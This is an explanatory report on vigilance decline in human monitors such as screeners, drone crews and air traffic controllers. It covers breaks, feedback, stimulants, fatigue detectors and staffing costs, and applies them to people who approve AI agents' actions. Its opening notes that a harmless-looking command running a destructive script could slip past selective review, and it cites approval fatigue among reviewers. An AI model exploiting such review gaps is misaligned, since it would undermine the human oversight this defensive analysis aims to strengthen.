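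Reviewing only consequential actions focuses reviewers' attention where a mistake would do serious harm. Auto mode, for example, lets agents edit files within a project without a check because users can undo those edits. Selective review works well if the organization can tell in advance which actions are consequential. A command that looks minor but runs a destructive script would escape review, so the rule has to be based on what a command will do as well as how it looks.

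Mitchell and colleagues also recommend planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do with threat image projection. Practice with planted errors may mainly help reviewers catch errors of the same kind, but an organization could use the results to measure its own reviewers' hit rate. A reviewer given ten planted errors a day would see 60 in six days, enough to estimate a hit rate of 80 percent to within about ten percentage points.

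## How long should a watch last, and what restores performance?

An organization that plants known targets in its operators' work can compare how often they detect them early and late in a watch, and use the difference to choose a watch length. The time limits for baggage screeners do not seem to have been set this way. Experiments suggest that a proper rest restores much of the performance lost during a watch, but that the benefit can fade within minutes. The evidence for other remedies is mixed. Shorter watches also require more staff and more handovers.

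### Very short interruptions

In 2011 Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras reported that very brief diversions from a task can keep performance from falling. The University of Illinois' *Brief diversions vastly improve focus, researchers find* describes their experiment, in which 84 people did a repetitive computer task for 50 minutes. A control group did only this task. Two other groups first memorized four digits and had to respond if one appeared during the task, but digits appeared for only one of these groups, twice in the session. A fourth group saw the digits and ignored them. Performance fell in every group except the one that responded to the digits.

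Ariga and Lleras argued that a goal fades when a person holds it in mind without a pause, much as people stop noticing the feel of their clothes. Briefly setting the goal aside would then renew it. If they were right, an employer could replace rest breaks with a trivial task every 15 or 20 minutes.

Larger experiments have not supported this. Helton and Russell (2012), in *Brief mental breaks and content-free cues may not keep you focused*, tested 498 people, some of whom switched briefly to another task or saw cues unrelated to the main one. Sensitivity fell and responses slowed by about the same amount in every group, and the statistical analysis favored no effect over a benefit. In a later experiment, in which people judged the lengths of lines, switching tasks also did not slow the decline, but a rest temporarily reversed it. Ariga and Lleras's result is a poor basis for a work schedule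 because it may have been due to chance, with only about 21 people in each group, and may depend on their particular task.

### Rest or a change of task

*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared complete rest with several other ways of spending a break. Students watched a small oval flash every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared slightly farther from the center of the screen than usual. In the larger of two experiments, 521 students worked for about three and a half minutes, spent just under two minutes on one of five activities, and then returned to the task. The table compares their performance just before and just after the interruption. A′ measures sensitivity, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect.

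| Activity during the interruption | Change in A′ | 95% interval | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | +0.053 | 0.034 to 0.072 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | +0.024 | −0.001 to 0.049 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | +0.004 | −0.019 to 0.027 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering the positions of dots | −0.011 | −0.035 to 0.013 | 18 ms slower |
| More of the same task | −0.043 | −0.065 to −0.020 | 41 ms slower |

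The gap in A′ between resting and carrying on corresponds to a large effect size, about 0.8. A′ averaged 0.900 at the start of the session and 0.865 just before the interruption, and the students who rested came back at 0.913, so their sensitivity seems to have recovered completely. Students had also slowed by about 49 milliseconds before the interruption, but resting recovered only 12 of those milliseconds.

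Helton and Russell took the results as support for resource depletion. They had predicted that rest would help most, followed by the letter memory task, which has the least in common with watching ovals. The other two new tasks would come next, in either order, and uninterrupted work last. The results matched this prediction for both A′ and response time. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit the prediction, so the researchers put the probability of a chance match at 1.7 percent.

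This overstates the evidence. Someone who rejected depletion could still expect rest to come first and uninterrupted work last. That leaves six possible orders for the three tasks in the middle, and two of them fit, so the chance of a match by luck alone is one in three.

The students who rested also saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell argue that a break of unknown length can become another vigil, because the person has to keep watching for it to end. Mackworth's observers likewise did worse while they waited for a telephone call. A drone operator on standby, who may have to return at any moment, therefore probably gets little rest.

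Other experiments have found less difference between rest and a change of task. Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki (2025), in *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, gave 45 students a test in which they had to press a key for every digit except one. Halfway through, some watched a three-minute film of landscapes, some did a color-naming test, and the others carried on. Accuracy fell significantly only in the group that carried on. But mind wandering increased in all three groups, so the breaks may have prevented mistakes without keeping the students focused. The groups, of 13 to 17 students each, were too small to show whether the film or the color-naming test worked better.

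Rees, Wiggins and colleagues, in *The impact of breaks on sustained attention*, tested five kinds of five-minute break in a simulated train control task, including sitting in silence, watching a music video and doing whatever the participant liked. According to a summary by Florida Tech, people who took any of these breaks performed better afterward than people who took none, and the kind of break made no significant difference.

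Getting away from the display seems to matter more than what people do instead, as long as the other activity isn't too similar. Moving a baggage screener from the X-ray machine to checking boarding passes may work nearly as well as a rest, but switching an image analyst from one video feed to another probably won't.

### How long the benefit lasts

Researchers at the National University of Singapore measured how quickly the benefit of a break wears off. Their 71 participants heard a tone every three seconds and clicked a mouse whenever one became quieter at the end. They worked for three 15-minute periods, separated by breaks of one, five or ten minutes.

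People responded about 53 milliseconds faster just after the first break than just before it, and about 39 milliseconds faster after the second, with small effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.25. Ten-minute breaks improved speed more than shorter ones, but people then slowed down more quickly. On average, they returned to their pre-break speed within five to seven minutes, whatever the length of the break. Despite both breaks, their hit rate fell by about seven percentage points from the first period to the last.

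The researchers suggested that people return from a long break willing to try harder but not fully recovered. That is plausible, although how long the benefit lasted varied enormously from person to person. Unlike in most breaks, participants also had to keep looking at a cross on the screen.

*An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* (2023) also found incomplete recovery. After 30 minutes of monitoring and a break, people's sensitivity over the next ten minutes was still lower than in the first ten. In the experiment on line lengths, the first rest break reversed the decline but the second did not. Mackworth's observers recovered fully, but they rested for half an hour.

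These results suggest that a few short breaks are not enough to justify a very long watch. If performance falls quickly in a particular job, an operator who gets a five-minute break every two hours will still spend most of the watch performing below their best.

### Should operators choose their own breaks?

In *Work design for airport security officers* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues had 72 students look for guns and knives in X-ray images for an hour. Some took breaks whenever they liked, some had two five-minute breaks, and others had two ten-minute breaks. The groups' performance did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that there may be good alternatives to the European rule, which requires screeners to stop for at least ten minutes after 20 minutes of continuous viewing.

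That conclusion is reasonable but needs better evidence. If the groups were equal in size, only 24 students followed each schedule, and an experiment that small would miss a medium-sized difference more often than not. Nobody had to work for the whole hour without a break, so the experiment also can't show how much breaks help.

Waldfogle, Garibaldi and colleagues (2021), in *'I need a break'*, compared people who chose the length of their break with people who had no choice and people who had no break. Performance declined in all three groups. Those who chose made fewer false alarms than those who had no choice, but they were also more reluctant to report a signal. This may not be an improvement in a job where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

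The strongest evidence for letting people choose when to stop is the airport trial in which screeners who could stop at any time within an hour did about as well as screeners who kept to 20 minutes. But people aren't always good judges of their own alertness. The drone crews who rated themselves at their best after three hours on shift may have felt that way without realizing they were missing things. Setting an upper limit and letting people stop earlier would protect against this.

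### Feedback and extra tasks

Feedback has a better record than most other remedies. It limited the decline in two of the three experiments by Robison and colleagues. But it requires somebody to know the right answer. A baggage screener learns at once about a missed test image, but nobody can tell a drone crew about a person whom everyone failed to see. To give feedback, a surveillance unit would have to insert known events into its video, which is harder to do convincingly than adding a picture of a gun to an X-ray image.

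Some researchers have tried to make people more alert with an extra task instead. *Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) describes an experiment that St. John and Risser published in 2007. Participants spent 45 minutes watching for a truck symbol that was slightly larger than the others. Whenever they missed one, they heard either a ring tone or a few digits that they had to rearrange in their heads. Both reduced misses by about 30 percent.

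The ring tone worked as well as the mental tasks, so the extra thinking was probably not what helped. A sound that follows every miss also gives feedback, which may explain the result better. St. John and Risser found that people with the steepest decline benefited most, but people who do unusually badly in one session tend to do better in another anyway.

French and colleagues then tested similar interruptions in a task much closer to a drone sensor operator's. Sixteen air force base employees watched two simulated video feeds of city intersections for 45 minutes. They looked for 11 kinds of suspicious behavior, which occurred about once every two and a half minutes and usually stayed visible for around 11 seconds. This time the interruptions came at random, regardless of misses.

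The random interruptions made no significant difference. With or without them, participants detected fewer targets in the second 15 minutes than in the first, and recovered somewhat in the last 15. Each session contained only about 18 targets, and only about eight people tried each kind of interruption, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, neither the random interruptions nor the chimes in the MIT drone simulation clearly helped, but interruptions that told people about a miss did.

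### Caffeine and brain stimulation

Stimulants can make sleepy people react faster, but that is different from helping a rested person through a long watch. Most of the trials that Alzahrani and colleagues reviewed kept military aircrew awake for a long time before testing them. In one trial with 30 participants, performance fell less during the night after 300 milligrams of caffeine (about three cups of coffee) than after a placebo. The benefit did not depend on how much caffeine people usually drank.

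Another trial gave caffeine, modafinil (a prescription stimulant) or a placebo to 32 air force personnel who had missed some sleep. Both drugs improved average reaction times on the Psychomotor Vigilance Task. Modafinil also reduced the number of slow responses, but the reduction with caffeine was not significant. On a second test, which combined monitoring with a tracking task, neither drug significantly reduced the share of signals missed. That share matters more to a surveillance crew than a slightly faster response, though a trial this small could have failed to detect a modest reduction.

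Stimulants also have limits when people are very tired. In a trial with 12 military pilots who stayed awake for 27 hours, modafinil did not significantly improve their simulated flying. The review's most favorable figure comes from fighter pilots on deployment, who reported benefits from modafinil on 95 percent of the 192 flights for which they took it. There was no placebo, and the pilots took the drug as a precaution two thirds of the time, so they had little way of knowing how they would have felt without it.

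The case for brain stimulation is weaker. *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks* (2023) tested it during a task in which people had to hold back a response to certain items. In the harder version, they held back on 59 percent of these items in the first block and 50 percent in the last. Stimulation did not significantly change their accuracy or the decline. Making the task easier helped more than stimulation did. In the easier version, accuracy stayed at about 65 percent throughout, with or without stimulation.

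### Detecting a tired operator

If a system could recognize a lapse as it happened, a supervisor could relieve operators when they needed it rather than on a fixed schedule. Researchers have looked for signs of lapses in brain activity, eye movements and heart rate. They have had some success in detecting changes in a person's state, but much less in showing that those changes are associated with missed signals.

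Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2014), in *Hypovigilance Detection for UCAV Operators Based on a Hidden Markov Model*, tried to detect low vigilance in the pilots of armed drones from electrical activity recorded at the scalp. They had no direct measure of vigilance to train their software on, so they labeled recordings from difficult tasks as normal vigilance and recordings from easy tasks as low vigilance. Software trained this way learns to distinguish easy tasks from difficult ones, but a pilot can be alert during an easy task or exhausted during a difficult one. The patterns also differed so much between people that each operator needed a separate model.

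Eye tracking has a similar weakness. Alzahrani and colleagues describe a study in which 14 Indian Air Force pilots fixed their eyes on new points more often during takeoff, landing and maneuvers. This measure is useful for tracking workload, but it doesn't reveal whether someone has stopped taking in a quiet display. Pupil size varied with the flying conditions in the simulator but not in real flight, because the light kept changing.

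The most recent attempt, *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026), uses wristbands and combines heart rate, breathing and three other signals into one risk score. Among 13 trainee controllers, the score changed significantly over a simulator session (p = 0.004), but results on the Psychomotor Vigilance Task did not (p = 0.379). Among 38 working controllers, the score did not change significantly over a shift (p = 0.084). The researchers also trained five conventional machine learning models in each setting and tested them in the other. Every model failed in at least one direction.

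Aich and colleagues conclude that their score detects the change more reliably than the reaction test. But the trainees' reactions had not measurably slowed, so perhaps their vigilance had not fallen and the wristband had picked up something else. Heart rate and breathing change for many reasons during a working day. Researchers could settle this only by planting targets in the controllers' work and checking whether people with worse scores missed more of them.

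Even a fairly accurate detector would raise many false alarms. Suppose an operator lapses in 5 percent of the minutes of an eight-hour shift, and a detector catches 80 percent of those minutes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would sound 42 times, or about once every 11 minutes, and 23 of those alarms would be false. An operator would soon be tempted to ignore it. Such a system might be more useful for showing a supervisor which hours and tasks produce the most warnings.

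### Where current limits come from

Rules on working time limit very different things. Some apply to a single watch, others to a shift or to a run of shifts.

| Work | Limit or usual practice | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray screening, European Union | 20 minutes, then at least 10 minutes away | Watch |
| X-ray screening, United States | 30 minutes, then about an hour away | Watch |
| US military drone missions | New crew typically after 8 hours | Shift |
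| Air traffic control, Australia | 10 shifts in a row and 80 hours | Run of shifts |
| Air traffic control, Canada | 8 days in a row | Run of shifts |
| Air traffic control, United States | 6 days in a row | Run of shifts |

The US screening figures come from *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015). The American limit allows a longer watch than the European one, but screeners who follow the American cycle spend only a third of their time at the X-ray machine, compared with up to two thirds under the European rule.

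Speed and colleagues say the origin of the 30-minute limit is unclear. They doubt that the vigilance research often used to justify it applies to screeners. In the experiments covered by the 1995 meta-analysis, no signal lasted longer than 1.5 seconds, whereas a screener can stop or reverse the belt. The European limit is stricter, and the screening trials give it little support.

To find a better limit, Speed and colleagues designed a test in which about 240 officers would examine simulated bags for two hours without a break. They planned to measure performance in five-minute periods to reveal any early decline. They also cite a 1985 review in which Craig observed that industrial inspectors often inspect for only 5 to 15 minutes at a time, even when the job lasts much longer. Waiting for parts or asking a colleague for advice breaks up the work. Someone who sits at a display for an hour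 may therefore have had several unofficial breaks.

French and colleagues give eight hours as the typical interval between crew changes for military drones, though one of the squadrons described earlier worked for twelve. They also note that performance starts to fall long before eight hours have passed. An eight-hour limit may prevent exhaustion, but it has little to do with the vigilance decrement. In August 2025, US regulators proposed a rule for routine commercial drone flights beyond the operator's sight, where much of the work would be supervising automation. A cap on those operators' daily hours would also leave open how long one person should watch a quiet display without a break.

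### Predicting fatigue and acting on it

Air traffic control shows that a limit or a warning achieves little if nobody can take over. On July 27, 2026, a Qantas turboprop landing at Sydney airport narrowly avoided a Qantas Boeing 737 that had permission to cross the runway. *Sydney airport near-miss involved controllers flagged as high-fatigue risk, records show* (Oladipo, 2026) reports that Australia's fatigue-management system had rated five of the ten controllers on duty as a high fatigue risk, including two of the three directly involved. The third had a medium rating.

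The ratings don't show that fatigue caused the near-miss. The system estimates risk from schedules and workload, without measuring how tired anyone is. Half the controllers on duty were rated high, so three chosen at random would include at least two with a high rating half the time. Investigators were still examining the incident, along with five other near-misses at the airport in about a month.

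Managers can respond to a high fatigue rating with longer breaks, less traffic for that controller, or an early end to the shift. But two controllers told Oladipo that staff routinely keep working despite high ratings, and that heavy traffic and short staffing make the remedies hard to use. One had never seen a controller sent home for being too tired. A shift manager understood the warning, calling the number of high ratings that morning "a bit insane".

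There are no uniform international rules on how long controllers may stay on duty. Countries have to run their own fatigue-management programs, which can suit local conditions better than a single worldwide limit. But these programs need spare staff, even if a wristband could detect fatigue perfectly. If relieving a tired controller means a colleague must handle twice the traffic or work overtime the next day, a manager may reasonably leave the tired controller in place.

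### What shorter watches cost

A hypothetical surveillance unit monitors four video feeds around the clock, with one operator per feed. It is choosing between 30-minute and two-hour watches, each followed by a 30-minute break. Operators work eight-hour shifts, and each is available for 220 shifts a year after days off, holidays and sickness.

With two-hour watches, each operator spends 120 of every 150 minutes at a display, so five people can cover four feeds. With 30-minute watches, each operator spends only half the time at a display, so the same four feeds need eight people. If each employee works 220 shifts a year, covering three shifts a day all year takes about 25 employees with two-hour watches (5 × 3 × 365 / 220) and about 40 with 30-minute watches.

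| | 30-minute watches | Two-hour watches |
|---|---|---|
| Operators on duty | 8 | 5 |
| Operators employed | 40 | 25 |
| Handovers per feed per day | 48 | 12 |
| Time within five minutes of a handover, per feed per day | 4 hours | 1 hour |

The last row matters because air traffic controllers in the 1959 experiment did markedly worse in their first five minutes after taking over. With shorter watches, someone who had just taken over would be monitoring each feed for 17 percent of the day instead of 4 percent.

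Whether short watches are worthwhile depends on how much performance falls. Suppose the hit rate drops by ten percentage points after the first half hour and stays there, as it might in a laboratory watch. That lowers the average hit rate over a two-hour watch by 7.5 points. Half-hour watches would avoid that loss and give a higher average hit rate unless newcomers' hit rates were more than 60 points lower for the first five minutes after each handover. If the hit rate drops by only one point, as in baggage screening, a six-point handover penalty would cancel the benefit.

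If a new operator needs 15 minutes to catch up, the break-even penalties fall to 20 points and 2 points. These calculations also overstate the benefit of short watches, because they assume that performance doesn't decline in the first half hour and that every break restores it completely.

The 15 extra employees would put three more people on duty at any time. Instead of using them to change the operator every half hour, the unit could have them overlap with outgoing operators to make handovers safer, or review recorded video for missed events. Either might catch more on a feed where context matters a great deal.

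### Why one number can't suit every task

The case for short watches is strongest when a signal is brief and doesn't come back, as in live video. It is also stronger when a machine sets the pace, because the operator can't slow down or pause on a bad day. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* (2021) lists shorter signals, more complex displays and higher event rates among the conditions that make the decline in performance larger, and describes an earlier start to the decline in difficult tasks.

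Working alone without feedback probably adds to the risk, since nothing interrupts a lapse or reveals a missed signal. Night work is another reason to shorten watches, but the schedule still has to leave enough time for sleep between shifts.

Rare targets are a weaker reason to shorten a watch than they seem, because a new operator will also expect to find nothing. Planted targets address that expectation more directly than a shorter watch does.

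Long watches make sense when knowledge of the situation builds up slowly and a handover loses much of it. They are also reasonable for people who set their own pace and can stop when they want, like the mammogram readers in England. For someone who approves an AI agent's actions, it might be better to start by limiting the number of requests in a sitting instead of the minutes. Refusals in Anthropic's test were rarer after 50 or more requests, although the test didn't separate the number of requests from the time spent on them.

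An organization could use these features to choose a provisional limit, then test it with planted targets. The test would vary the length of the watch and count misses both late in the watch and after handovers. Pooling results across a team would take much less time than comparing individuals, and the team's average is enough to set a schedule.
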